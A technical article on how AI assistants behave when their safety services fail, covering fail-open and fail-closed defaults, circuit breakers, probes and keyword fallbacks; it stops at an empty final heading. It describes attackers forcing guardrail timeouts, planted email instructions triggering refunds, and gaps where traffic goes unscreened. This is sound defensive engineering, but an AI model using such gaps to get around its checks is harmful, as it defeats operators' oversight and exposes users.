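# Degraded operating modes for AI assistants when safety services are unavailable

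## What happens when an assistant loses its safety checks

An AI assistant is a product built on a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to what a user types. The company that runs the assistant, its operator, usually adds a safety service to help keep harmful material out of the conversation. This is a system separate from the assistant's model that judges whether each prompt, answer or action may go ahead and returns a verdict, such as allow or block. Vendors sell these services as guardrails, content filters or moderation APIs. Like other online services, they sometimes go down. A degraded mode is a planned way of running with reduced checks, functions or speed while a safety service is unavailable. It lies between two cruder responses, serving everything unchecked and refusing everything.

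### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant to take back a pair of shoes and refund the card. Completing the refund involves six safety checks. The first screens the prompt for harmful requests and for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model break its own rules. If the prompt passes, the model proposes looking up the order with a tool, a function through which it acts on other software. The second check examines this call before the tool runs, and the third examines the result, because an order note or an email can contain instructions that a stranger planted there. The model then proposes the refund, which is another tool call with a check before and after it. The sixth check examines the finished answer before the customer sees it.

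Microsoft lists the same four checkpoints for Foundry, its platform for hosting models and agents (assistants that choose and take actions). They are user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool checks are still in preview and work only for agents.

In the library that OpenAI's *Quickstart* introduces, some safety checks run before the model starts, some run alongside it, and some run on the text it has produced. Running a check alongside the model hides the check's delay from the user, but if the check never returns a result, the operator has already generated and paid for the answer. Streaming makes this worse because it sends the answer to the user piece by piece as the model writes it, so part of the answer may be on the screen before the check fails.

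### How a verdict goes missing

The simplest cause is an error in which the service crashes or the check cannot start. Mend's *Error handling*, which documents a guardrail library from a software-security company, lists examples such as a bad configuration, a missing dependency, an invalid model name and a network fault inside the check. Most of these originate with the operator, often in a new release, so a vendor's status page can show no outage while every check fails.

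Timeouts are subtler, because the service may be working but responding too slowly. Many checks are themselves language models. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, a guide to the guardrails in its AI Gateway, gives a typical delay of about 500 milliseconds per request for its checking model, and more for long texts. The caller sets a deadline and treats the check as failed if no response arrives in time. Deadlines vary considerably. Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails*, the manual for a service that detects secrets and personal data, gives a default of 12 seconds and a maximum of 60.

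Retrying helps with some timeouts but makes users wait longer. LiteLLM is a gateway, software that sits between an application and its model providers and can call a safety service. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* describes an interface in which the longest possible wait is the timeout multiplied by the number of attempts, including the first, so a 5-second timeout with one retry can hold a user for 10 seconds. LiteLLM does not retry refused connections, on the reasoning that a server that refuses a connection rarely recovers within a single request.

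Overload often shows up as a timeout. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), an engineer's blog post, argues that operators tend to give the checking model only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so the checker saturates first in a traffic spike and its queue grows until calls time out. The post offers no measurements, but an operator can confirm the mechanism by running a load test with the checks switched on.

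A safety service may also send a reply that the assistant can't use. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* covers a service that scores each item from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of a violation. LiteLLM accepts only a well-formed reply with a number in that range. It treats the check as failed if the score is missing, sent as text, or above 1, or if the reply includes an error flag alongside a valid score. Without these rules, careless code might read a missing score as zero, which would mark the item as harmless.

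An assistant can also lose permission to use the safety service because an access key expires, someone removes a role from an account, or the operator uses up its quota. The service is healthy but rejects this caller's requests, and neither waiting nor retrying fixes the problem.

Some content goes unchecked even when the safety service is working. By default, Fiddler scans up to 50,000 characters per request and lets ordinary message text beyond that limit pass unscanned. An operator who assumes that everything was checked before an outage will therefore overestimate how much protection was lost.

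Attackers can cause some of these failures on purpose. Penserai's *LLM Guardrails*, the documentation for a small open-source gateway called Acteon, describes how an attacker can make a check time out by sending an oversized prompt or one that triggers a long chain of reasoning in the checking model. The attacker's gain depends on how the operator's software responds to the timeout.

### Fail open and fail closed

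When a safety check returns no verdict, the software must let the item through (fail open), block it (fail closed), or hand it to a degraded mode. If nobody has chosen one of these, the result depends on how some library handles errors.

Failing open keeps the assistant available to everyone but removes the check for as long as the outage lasts. tianpan.co's *Build vs Buy for Guardrails* argues that the check matters most during these outages, because guardrails tend to fail during unusual traffic, which often accompanies abuse. The post gives no data linking guardrail failures to abuse, though forced timeouts like those Penserai describes would create that link.

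An assistant that fails closed is no more available than its safety service. If the vendor promises 99.9% availability, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month without breaking that promise. During that time the assistant answers nobody, even if its own model and data are working.

The same post recommends deciding separately for each check, based on how much damage a miss would do. A filter that blanks out personal data can probably fail open, with a log entry and a later re-check. A jailbreak check on an assistant that can issue refunds or send emails should probably fail closed. This is one engineer's judgement, and some privacy officers would dispute the advice on personal data, because it is hard to undo the harm once the wrong person has read it.

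Developers train models to decline certain requests, and an assistant keeps these trained refusals in every degraded mode because they are part of the same model that writes the answers. If an operator switches to a different model, the assistant has that model's refusals instead. Trained refusals miss some harmful requests, which is why operators also use separate safety services. Trained refusals are weakest as a replacement for tool checks. For example, a model may treat a refund requested by instructions hidden in an email as ordinary work and issue it.

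### What current products do by default

Google has built Model Armor, Google Cloud's service for screening prompts and responses, into its platform for Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips screening and continues with the request if Model Armor isn't offered in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Google warns that this can occasionally let unscreened prompts or responses through.

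The integration handles configuration mistakes differently. In the mode that blocks violations, it still reports permission and quota errors. If the platform routes a request to a region that lacks the operator's template (the saved set of filter settings), the request fails, but if the region lacks Model Armor itself, the request goes through unscreened. When an operator turns on project-wide protection from the command line, Google's default is to inspect and not block. An operator who keeps that default loses only a record of violations when Model Armor goes down.

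Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, runs both prompts and answers through a set of classifiers. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering". The reply carries HTTP status 200, the code for success, just as it would for an answer that passed the filter. It differs only by including an error object in the `content_filter_results` field, with a message that the contents are not filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check for this error. An application that checks only the status code will show the user an unfiltered answer and record a success.

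Even a careful developer could easily miss a failed output filter. A user of Microsoft Tech Community, the company's forum, posted a response from January 2025 in which the prompt filter had run normally and the output filter had returned an error, but the answer had come through anyway. The error was in a field named `content_filter_result`, in the singular, while the plural field was present and empty. Code written to Microsoft's advice would have checked the plural field and found no problem. The user had been testing a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting, which the model wrongly explained as clapping, so this unfiltered answer did no harm. A single post can't show how common the failure is, though the user complained that the error appeared every time.

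Gateways and guardrail libraries mostly let the operator choose whether to fail open or closed, and ship with a default setting. The settings can be hard to tell apart. Cisco's *Fail modes* is largely an explanation that its DefenseClaw software for agents uses "fail open" and "fail closed" for three different controls. One governs bad replies, another governs an unreachable gateway, and the third overrides the first for a single session. Defaults differ between products, and LiteLLM ships with both fail-open and fail-closed defaults.

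| Product | Default when no verdict arrives | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, generic interface | Blocks | `unreachable_fallback`, `fail_on_error` |
| LiteLLM, Gray Swan Cygnal | Continues | `fail_open: false` |
| Fiddler, behind LiteLLM | Blocks if the service is unreachable; continues if a detector inside it fails | `failure_mode: closed` |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Blocks if any harm category is on "block"; continues if categories are only on "flag" | The action for each category |
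| OpenAI guardrail library | Continues | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` |
| Mend guardrail library | Continues | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` |
| Penserai's Acteon | Blocks | `fail_open = true` |
| Cisco DefenseClaw | Continues | `hook_fail_mode`, `DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY` |

Acteon used to fail open. Penserai reversed the default because it believes operators who turn on a guardrail expect an action not to go ahead if the check did not run. It still recommends failing open for advisory checks on internal work that must not stall when an outside model is down. Cloudflare's rule bases the outcome on the operator's existing settings, which is sensible but blunt. If an operator blocks one category and only flags the other thirteen, every request is blocked when the checking model stops responding.

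The most awkward case is not obvious from the Fiddler row. When a detector inside Fiddler times out under the default setting, Fiddler sends LiteLLM a normal success code and the action `NONE`, the same reply it gives for text it has scanned and found clean. LiteLLM therefore detects no failure, and its own fail-closed setting does not take effect. Fiddler keeps the fail-open default for backward compatibility and tells security-sensitive customers to set both layers to fail closed.

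OpenAI and Mend both call continuing after a failed check "fail-safe" and the strict setting "fail-secure", though many readers would assume the reverse. The terms match the usage for electric door locks, where a fail-safe lock opens in a power cut so that people can get out.

### Official texts that allow for a middle course

Two widely used official texts describe something between the extremes. One is Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under its control CP-12, "Safe Mode", a system enters a restricted mode when it detects certain conditions, and the organisation defines both the conditions and the restrictions. An assistant that switches off its tools during an outage would be using a safe mode. CP-13, "Alternative Security Mechanisms", calls for a substitute "when the primary means of implementing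 the security function is unavailable or compromised". NIST accepts that the substitute may be less effective than the original. An example would be a keyword list standing in for a guard model (a model trained to classify text or actions as safe or unsafe). The other text is the EU AI Act. Its Article 15 provides that the robustness of high-risk AI systems may be achieved "through technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article does not require such plans, and an assistant that handles shoe returns would ordinarily fall outside the high-risk class.

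### Measuring what an outage costs

Modes can be compared on three measures. Recall is the share of harmful items that a check catches. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it blocks. The served share is the share of legitimate requests that the assistant answers during the outage. If *H* harmful and *L* legitimate requests arrive, a check with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* lets through (1 − *r*) × *H* harmful requests and blocks *f* × *L* legitimate ones. If that check is the only obstacle, the served share is 1 − *f*. It is lower if the mode also withdraws a feature that some requests need, or makes people wait until they give up.

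Suppose an assistant receives 100 requests a second, of which 0.5% are harmful, and its safety service goes down for 30 minutes, which is within the monthly downtime allowed by a 99.9% availability promise. In that time it receives 180,000 requests, 900 of them harmful and 179,100 legitimate. If the assistant fails open, recall is zero and the served share is 100%. All 900 harmful requests reach the model, which answers those that its trained refusals don't stop. If the assistant fails closed, it blocks all 180,000 requests, including the legitimate ones.

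Because harmful requests are so rare here, a one-point change in recall affects 9 harmful requests, while a one-point change in the false-positive rate affects 1,791 legitimate ones. A stand-in check with 60% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, both figures made up for illustration, would miss 360 harmful requests and refuse 3,582 legitimate ones. Whether that is better than failing open depends on what the 540 requests it caught would have done, since refusing a recipe request does much less harm than issuing an unauthorised refund. The 0.5% share of harmful requests is also an assumption. If word of an outage spread and attackers sent twice their usual traffic, the 900 harmful requests would become 1,800, and every estimate of missed harm would double.

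Whichever mode operators choose, it takes effect only when the software stops waiting for the broken service. LiteLLM's default timeout for Cygnal is 30 seconds. If the service accepted connections and then hung, the example assistant would have 3,000 requests waiting on the input check at any moment. Because that integration fails open, each user would wait 30 seconds and then get an unchecked answer. Operators avoid this with a circuit breaker, which stops calls to a failing service and later tests whether it has recovered.

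## Detecting the failure, switching modes and testing the switch

An operator's software gives the safety service a deadline for its verdict, retries a limited number of times if the verdict is late, and identifies the type of failure. If the failures continue, a circuit breaker stops the calls and the assistant enters its degraded mode.

### Timeouts and retries

The software needs a deadline because, until a reply arrives, it cannot tell whether the service it is calling has crashed or is just slow. AWS's *Challenges with distributed systems* notes that it is not always possible to know whether something failed.

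The right deadline depends on how long the check normally takes. According to tianpan.co, a lightweight jailbreak detector takes roughly 15 to 40 milliseconds and a dedicated moderation classifier takes under 90, while a guard model of 8 billion parameters has longer and less predictable delays. *Implementing AI Guardrails*, Bhavsar's guide for the software company Splunk, recommends a window of 50 to 200 milliseconds. These are rules of thumb, so an operator has to measure its own service. For example, a 200-millisecond deadline would time out most calls to a checking model like Cloudflare's, which typically needs about 500.

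If the operator sets the deadline so that 99% of healthy calls finish in time, a refund that needs six checks has a 5.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of at least one timeout even when the service is working normally. A deadline that 99.9% of healthy calls meet cuts this to 0.6% but lengthens the wait when the service is down. Long inputs take longer to check, so they are more likely to time out under a fixed deadline. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds one second for every 32 kilobytes of request when it waits for its main model to start replying, and a safety check could use the same rule.

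Retrying recovers most isolated timeouts. Callers usually wait a little longer before each attempt, for example 100 milliseconds and then 200, and add a small random delay so that thousands of them don't retry at the same instant. Claude Code retries temporary failures of its main model up to 10 times in this way. That suits a programmer who would rather wait than lose the work, but a safety check on a chat message has only a fraction of a second to spare, so it can be retried once at most.

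Retries are also risky when the service is overloaded. In the blog post *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, AWS engineer Brooker (2022) argues that overload often triggers retries, which then tend to make it worse. An assistant that sends 100 checks a second and allows two retries will, once every call fails, send 300 a second to a service that could not handle 100. An operator can limit the extra load by capping retries at a small share of all calls.

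### Sorting the failure

Retrying only makes sense if the next attempt could end differently. Claude Code's auto mode is a useful example of sorting failures this way. In this mode, a classifier approves or denies the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to confirm each one. Anthropic documents what happens when the classifier gives no verdict. The table groups these cases, and its last column gives a recommendation for operators in general.

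| Failure | Example in Claude Code | Does a retry help? | Should it count towards a change of mode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service is struggling | Overload, server error, timeout, lost connection | Often, after a delay | Yes |
| The caller has lost access | Expired login | Yes, once the software has renewed the login | Yes, if renewal fails |
| The caller never had access | A cloud account without permission to use the classifier model | No | Yes, with an alert to the operator |
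| One item cannot be checked | A conversation too long for the classifier | Only after shortening it | No |

Failures to access a safety service deserve more care than they usually get. Before version 2.1.216 of Claude Code, an expired login made every classifier request fail, even though the classifier itself was working. Auto mode then denied every checked action until the login was refreshed. Claude Code now renews the login and retries once.

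Failures tied to a single item should not count towards the switch to degraded mode, because otherwise a few users with very long conversations could push everyone into it. Claude Code does something similar when a filter on Anthropic's servers refuses the classifier's own request because of something earlier in the conversation. It denies the action, tells the model that the denial is not a judgement on the action's safety, and leaves the denial out of the count that pauses auto mode.

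### The circuit breaker

A circuit breaker has three states. In the closed state, calls go to the safety service as normal. In the open state, the software stops calling the service and immediately uses the degraded mode. In the half-open state, it tests whether the service has recovered. The pseudocode below is illustrative, and its thresholds are invented.

```
WINDOW     = 10 seconds     # how far back to count
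MIN_CALLS  = 50             # ignore smaller samples
OPEN_AT    = 50% failed
COOL_OFF   = 30 seconds
NEEDED     = 20 good probes in a row

check(item):
    if state is CLOSED:
        verdict = call_service(item, deadline = 0.5 seconds)
        record whether a verdict arrived
        if calls in WINDOW >= MIN_CALLS and failures >= OPEN_AT:
            state = OPEN; opened_at = now
        if verdict arrived: return verdict
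    return degraded_check(item)

every second:
    if state is OPEN and now - opened_at >= COOL_OFF:
        state = HALF_OPEN; good = 0
    if state is HALF_OPEN:
        if probe() gives the expected verdicts in time:
            good = good + 1
            if good == NEEDED: state = CLOSED; clear the window
        else:
            state = OPEN; opened_at = now
```

This breaker tests recovery in the half-open state by sending probes, which are test items whose correct verdict the operator already knows. Many breakers let a few live requests through instead, which makes users wait on a service that may still be broken.

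The deadline largely determines how fast the breaker reacts. If the service stops replying altogether at 100 checks a second, failures fill half the window after about 5 seconds, when roughly 500 requests have arrived. With the 30-second default deadline in LiteLLM's Cygnal integration, the breaker could not open for at least 30 seconds.

The thresholds for entering and leaving degraded mode should differ, or the assistant will flip back and forth. If a service fails about half its calls and both thresholds are 50%, the breaker would open and close every few seconds, and a user could have a tool in one message and lose it in the next. A breaker that closes after one successful probe has the same problem, because the probe succeeds half the time. Requiring 20 successful probes in a row reduces the chance of closing on that service to about one in a million, while a service that fails 1% of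 calls still passes the test 82% of the time.

Twenty probes at one per second don't test the service's capacity. A service that failed under 100 checks a second may easily handle one a second, then fail again if all the traffic returns at once. The operator should therefore return traffic in steps, perhaps 5%, then 25%, then all of it, with the breaker ready to open at each step.

Counting consecutive failures is simpler than measuring a failure rate, and it works for a single session with little traffic. When the server that reviews Claude Code's actions returns no verdict, auto mode denies the action, and after ten such responses in a row it ends the turn. This detects a complete outage quickly, but it would rarely detect a service that fails at random half the time, because ten misses in a row would take about 2,000 responses on average. That delay is acceptable in Claude Code because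 it denies every unchecked action, but an assistant that fails open would let unchecked actions through in the meantime.

Brooker answers the question in his title with "Maybe", because the operator first has to know which problem the breaker is meant to solve. A breaker saves users from long waits and takes load off a struggling service. It can also turn a partial failure into a total one by cutting off a service that still answers most calls correctly, which is a reason to make each breaker cover as little as possible.

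### One region or one check at a time

Failures are often local. Notes on distributed systems from Rutgers University describe a service that callers can reach from one data centre but not another. At AWS, infrastructure teams avoid releasing changes to several Availability Zones (groups of data centres with separate power and networks) at once, so a bad release should affect one zone first. An operator with one breaker for each region can keep full checks running in unaffected regions.

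The same goes for separate checks. If the output check fails while the prompt check works, only the output check needs a substitute. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* describes separate settings for prompts and answers in the company's AISIX gateway, which apply when a check depends on an outside service. Both settings now block unscreened traffic by default, though the prompt setting used to let it through. A shop could let prompts pass unscreened and still withhold unscreened answers.

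If each server's circuit breaker keeps its own failure count, servers can switch modes a few seconds apart, and a customer whose messages reach different servers can have them handled differently. Storing the breaker state centrally fixes this but adds a dependency that all the servers share.

### Requests in progress

When the breaker opens, some requests are partway through. If a prompt is still waiting for its verdict, the software cancels the call and runs the degraded mode's check. If the original verdict arrives late, the software should log it. If that verdict is "block" and the answer is still on the screen, the software can also withdraw the answer.

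A filter failure is harder to handle when the answer is streamed. By default, Azure OpenAI holds back each chunk of text until the filter has cleared it, so a failure leaves only the last chunk undecided. Microsoft also offers an asynchronous filter that sends text at once and checks it afterwards. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, its messages include a number called `check_offset`, which marks how far the filter has fully checked the text. If those messages stop, the software can use the last `check_offset` to identify exactly which part of the answer is unchecked, then run the substitute check on it or remove it. tianpan.co recommends showing a clear retraction message rather than leaving a half-finished paragraph.

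Retrying after a failure risks running the same tool call twice. If Claude Code loses the connection after its model has completed a tool call, it keeps the completed work and continues from there, because resending the whole request could run the call again. A shop's AI assistant faces the same risk with refunds, and can attach a unique number to each one so that the payment system rejects duplicates.

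A verdict from before the switch remains valid, but only for the exact item the service judged. Claude Code enforces this in normal operation too. If a hook (a script that runs at set points in the agent's work) alters a tool call after the review, Claude Code denies the call because the review does not cover the altered version.

A message that went unchecked during the outage stays in the conversation history after the service returns, and the model reads it again with every new request. AISIX scans every message in a request by default, but operators can restrict the scan to the latest turn so that one old match doesn't keep blocking a long session. With that restriction, the restored check never scans the messages that the model answered during the outage. A full scan of the first request after recovery would cover them.

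### When the service fails silently

A circuit breaker counts missing verdicts, so it won't detect a service that replies on time but marks everything as safe, or traffic that never reaches the service.

*A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes a small version of the first problem. A guard script relied on a helper program for its list of patterns. When the helper failed, the script had no patterns, found nothing to check, and exited with the code for success, just as it would have if there were no danger. Whether the helper worked depended on which of three Python installations the session used, and everyday sessions used one where it worked, so nothing seemed wrong.

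Well-designed services report what their filters found separately from whether the filters ran. Model Armor's reply has a field for each, and the second takes the value `SUCCESS`, `PARTIAL` or `FAILURE`. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* reference adds that a filter may not run because of a server error or a permission problem. An application that reads only "no match found" could therefore mistake a filter that never ran for one that found nothing.

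Azure OpenAI's error notice can appear in either `content_filter_results` or `content_filter_result`, but the best-practice list in *Content filtering* mentions only the second. Code should check both fields and treat the absence of both as a failure. In general, software should confirm that screening ran rather than infer it from the absence of an error message.

Traffic that bypasses the service is harder to notice, because the service returns no reply to inspect. Microsoft does not apply its content filter to audio models such as Whisper. In AISIX, no guardrail covers uploaded files, regardless of configuration, and API7 warns that the usage records do not mark the gap. AISIX also allows a guardrail to be attached to nothing. If an operator deletes the model a guardrail was attached to, the guardrail stays on the list and checks nothing, though the dashboard labels it as not attached.

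In AISIX, guardrails attached to a model apply only to requests that address that model by name. If a request addresses a group of models, the guardrails on the group's members don't run, even when the gateway passes the request to one of them. An operator who switches to a backup model with a different name during an outage could therefore lose checks that were still working. Attaching guardrails to the whole environment avoids this.

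### Probes with known verdicts

Probes detect a service that marks everything as safe. The operator regularly sends the service a few items it should block and a few it should allow, and treats a wrong verdict as a failure. Both kinds are needed because a service that blocks everything would pass a test of only harmful items.

A probe should take the same route as a customer's message, through the same gateway and with the same access key and model name. A probe sent directly to the vendor can show that the vendor is working, but it misses every fault in between. Probes must also bypass stored verdicts, because a stored verdict doesn't show whether the service is working now. Microsoft monitors Azure OpenAI for signs of misuse, so an operator should find out how its vendor treats harmful test items before sending thousands of them.

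One probe can miss a fault that affects only some of the vendor's servers. If one server in five marks everything as safe, a single harmful probe has a 20% chance of reaching it. With ten probes, the chance that at least one reaches it is 89%.

Small probes don't reveal a gradual decline. To detect one, tianpan.co recommends running the live service on a schedule against a fixed set of cases that the operator has labelled, and tracking the scores for each harm category. Vendors update their classifiers without notice, and because the test set never changes, a shift in scores suggests that the service has changed. Model Armor's replies include the filter version in use, so an operator can match a shift to a release.

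The share of requests that the service blocks is another signal, and it takes no extra effort to collect. If the example assistant's service has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, it blocks about 14 requests every ten seconds. Ten seconds without a block would happen by chance about once in two million such periods, so a sudden zero almost certainly means a fault. An assistant that gets one request a minute would see a block only every 69 minutes on average. Its operator would need to see no blocks for about three and a half hours to be 95% confident that something was wrong, so probes are far more valuable for assistants with little traffic.

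The operator can find traffic that never reached the service by comparing the number of answers sent with the number of verdicts received. Each answer should have the verdicts that its route requires. This comparison would expose the uploaded files and the misnamed backup model, which a probe on the main route would miss.

### Recording the mode and showing it to users

For every request, the system should record the mode in force, the check that was missing, the reason, the region and the version of whatever check ran in its place. Without this record, an operator can't tell afterwards which answers to re-check. According to tianpan.co, operators should also count each bypass and be able to set an alarm on it, whereas many systems only write a line in a debug log.

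AISIX is a fairly complete model for recording bypasses, with a short reason for each one, such as `lakera_timeout`, and a separate counter. But if a request skips two checks, the log keeps only the first reason. A request can also be both bypassed and blocked, for example when the prompt check fails open and the output check later refuses the answer. The record then reads "blocked" even though the prompt reached the model unscreened. An empty bypass field is weak evidence that screening worked, because some paths scan a damaged copy of the text without recording the damage.

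Users need to know whether the assistant refused their request because it was harmful or because the safety service could not check it. People often rephrase a harmless question when they don't understand why it was refused. AISIX uses the same error status for both cases but adds a message that a guardrail "could not evaluate" the content. Claude Code names the unavailable classifier model, gives a cause such as "rate-limited" where it can, and counts down to the next attempt.

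An agent also needs this information, because otherwise it may keep repeating a refused action or look for a way around the refusal. When Claude Code denies an action because it received no verdict, it tells the model whether one retry could help. Public assistants should tell strangers less. "Refunds are unavailable for the moment" is enough for a customer, and naming the filter that is down mostly helps people who want to exploit the outage.

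Neither users nor the model should be able to change the mode. Text in a conversation or a planted email could claim that the safety service is down and that the usual rules no longer apply. The software should take the mode only from its own configuration, which the assistant's tools cannot write to. In Claude Code, administrators can disable auto mode through managed settings, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. A variable on the developer's machine moves the classifier from Anthropic's servers back to the program itself, but the check still runs. A local variable that turned the check off would be a poor design for an agent that can run commands on the same machine.

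### Amazon's argument against fallbacks

These mechanisms assume that a substitute is worth having. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (December 2019), by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, disputes that. His blog, A Nickel's Worth (2019), traces the article to an internal Amazon document from 2006. dotat.at's *Modes Considered Harmful* (2006) treats the number of modes a system can be in as one of the most important measures of its complexity.

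Gabrielson distinguishes fallback, which uses a different mechanism to get the same result, from failover, which repeats the work on another copy of the same thing. His main complaint is that fallback rarely runs, so engineers forget how it works and find its bugs months or years later, during an outage. It is also hard to test because its triggers, such as overload across many machines, are hard to reproduce. Fallback can fail too, and it can put sudden load on another part of the system.

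His example is an Amazon outage from around 2001. The retail website showed each product's shipping speeds, which it read from a supply-chain database. The database couldn't keep up, so the team put a cache, a store of recent answers, on every web server. If a cache failed, that server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every server then queried the database at once, and it locked up. The whole website went down, and fulfilment centres worldwide stopped because they depended on the same database. Without the fallback to direct queries, customers would only have lost the shipping speeds.

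An AI assistant can fail in much the same way. Suppose the operator keeps a small guard model on a few servers as a substitute for a hosted safety service. When the hosted service fails, all its traffic moves to servers that have never handled that load. If those servers also run the assistant's main model, the extra load could take down the assistant too.

Gabrielson also asks why anyone would bother with the cache if the direct route were more reliable. This objection applies less well to safety checks, because a keyword list can be far more dependable than a hosted model but much worse at catching harm. An operator therefore has good reason to prefer the hosted model on normal days and the keyword list during an outage.

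An assistant cannot avoid having a second mode, because failing open and failing closed also rely on code that seldom runs. Gabrielson would rather spend the effort making the main service more reliable and let the caller handle the error. For an assistant, that usually means failing closed and asking the user to try again. This is reasonable if outages are short and rare, but a poor choice if people depend on the assistant.

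Another of his alternatives is to deliver whatever a request needs in advance. AWS does this with the credentials its virtual servers use, which remain valid for many hours even if the delivery system breaks. An operator can also store blocklists and a guard model's weights on the assistant's own servers before anything fails.

### Keeping the substitute in use

Gabrielson accepts that some systems need a fallback, and he advises running it in production as often as possible. One way is to send a small part of normal traffic through the substitute and act on its verdicts. This reduces safety somewhat. If 2% of the example assistant's requests went to a check with 60% recall instead of one with 90%, about 260 more harmful requests would get through each day. The operator can avoid that loss by running both checks on the sample and acting only on the main check's verdicts, which still reveals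 bugs and wrong verdicts.

Sampling doesn't test capacity, though. A substitute that normally handles 2% of the traffic gets fifty times its usual load at the switch, the same kind of overload as in the Amazon outage. Running both checks on all traffic removes this risk because the substitute's load doesn't change at the switch. In Gabrielson's terms, the switch is then a failover. A keyword list needs little extra hardware for this, but a guard model needs enough to check all traffic every day. The operator can also measure how often the two checks disagree on live traffic. Blocking a request whenever either check flags it increases recall but also adds false positives. Checks with false-positive rates of 1% and 2% could together block up to 3% of legitimate requests.

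Even two checks that run all the time don't test the switch itself. A breaker that has never opened may have the wrong threshold, the notice to users may be missing, and the alarm may go to someone who has left the company. Only a drill can reveal these faults. There are few public examples to follow. One account, on tianpan.co, describes a night when every request to an assistant failed for forty minutes because a classifier timed out, but it names no company or date, so it is better read as an illustration than as an incident report.

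*Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, records that version 2.1.278 moved the action classifier to Anthropic's servers by default on 19 September 2026, and that version 2.1.280 followed on 22 September. Before 2.1.280, according to Anthropic, Claude Code denied each action that lacked a verdict and carried on without limit, so the stop after ten missing verdicts came later than the move to the servers. This history does not document an outage, but it suggests that the rules for missing verdicts need revision once a check is in daily use.

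A drill can start in a test environment, where the operator makes a stand-in for the safety service in turn refuse connections, reply too slowly, send malformed replies, and mark everything as safe. Each fault should trigger a different part of the software, and the probes should catch the last one without the timeout code running. The operator then repeats the drill on live traffic in one region at a quiet hour, with staff ready to reverse it. Cutting off a single server isn't enough. Gabrielson points out that simulating one cache failure would not have revealed Amazon's problem, which appeared only when many machines failed together.

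Before the drill, the operator should write down the expected results. For example, the breaker should open within 10 seconds, the log should show the correct mode for every request during the drill, and full checks should return within 5 minutes of the service's recovery. During the drill, the operator can measure the degraded mode's recall by sending known harmful probes, and its served share by counting the legitimate requests answered. The operator should repeat the drill after any change to the gateway, the model names or the safety service, because each of these can break the switch without affecting normal operation.

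## Keyword lists and stored verdicts

When a hosted safety service stops responding, the assistant's own servers can still search text for listed words and patterns, compare its fingerprint with those of known harmful items, or reuse the service's earlier verdict on the same text. These checks finish in milliseconds and need no network connection, but they only catch things that somebody has seen or thought of before.

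### Words and patterns

A keyword check compares text with a blocklist and returns any entries that match. An entry can be a word, a phrase or a regular expression (regex), which is a pattern that can match many different strings, such as any 16 digits in a row.

The software first normalises the text so that small changes in spelling don't hide a listed word. It converts capitals to lower case, deletes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters with standard ones, such as a Cyrillic "а" with a Latin "a". It can also reduce each word to its dictionary form, which turns "bombs" into "bomb".

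A keyword search that ignores word boundaries finds "bomb" inside "bomber jacket", so a clothes shop's assistant would refuse to discuss the jacket. A search for whole words avoids this but misses "bombs" unless the software first reduces it to "bomb". Neither method helps with "bath bomb", so the operator needs an exception for that phrase or a longer entry such as "make a bomb". Chinese, Japanese and Thai put no spaces between words, so the software must split the text with a dictionary or accept matches that span two words.

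The Aho–Corasick algorithm, the classic method for multi-pattern search, merges all the entries in a list into one tree-shaped structure and then reads the text once. The search time therefore depends on the length of the text and hardly at all on the length of the list. Searching for 10,000 entries one at a time would mean reading the text 10,000 times.

Another method splits the text into words and looks them up in a table. *FLAME* (Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that checks the answers of a medical chat service this way. It reduces words to their dictionary forms and blocks the message if any word, or any pair or triple of neighbouring words, is on a list of about 100,000 entries. Checking a message takes 4.3 milliseconds on average and uses a tenth of a processor core and 100 megabytes of memory. One process checking messages in turn could handle more than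 200 a second, twice the traffic of the example assistant.

Regexes are more flexible than keyword lists, but their running time is less predictable. Some regex engines try so many ways to match a pattern that a specially written message can take seconds to process. An attacker who had timed out the main check could then time out the regex check too, unless the operator uses an engine whose running time grows only in proportion to the message's length.

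Patterns work best on items with a fixed format. The last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others, so software that checks it rejects nine out of ten random strings of digits. Many access keys begin with a known prefix. An assistant can therefore keep much of its protection against leaked secrets during an outage, but patterns work less well on threats and encouragement of self-harm, which have no fixed format.

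A word list's effectiveness depends largely on how the operator builds it. Bakulin and colleagues had an unmoderated language model write many messages on each topic they wanted to ban. They broke these messages into word groups, dropped the rare and short ones, and then deleted any that matched one of 20,000 harmless messages. The process takes a few hours on one processor. Any operator can repeat the last step on its own past traffic.

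### Fingerprints of known harmful items

A hash function turns an item of any size into a short string called a hash. The same item always gives the same hash, and with a good function two different items practically never share one. The software hashes a file, image, web address or prompt and checks whether the result is in a list of hashes of known harmful items. The lookup takes about as long for a million entries as for a thousand.

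A list of 100,000 SHA-256 hashes, at 32 bytes each, takes up only 3.2 megabytes. Some systems save space by storing only the start of each hash and checking any match with a server. If an operator kept only the first 32 bits of 100,000 hashes, about one harmless item in 43,000 would match by chance. An operator planning for outages should store the full hashes, because the server that confirms matches may also be down.

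Changing a single character gives a completely different hash. Fingerprints therefore suit things that people copy without editing, such as malware, phishing links and jailbreak prompts that circulate online. For images, operators can use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses a picture but produce some false matches. Fingerprints are of little help in the output check, because a language model seldom writes the same answer twice.

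### Stored verdicts

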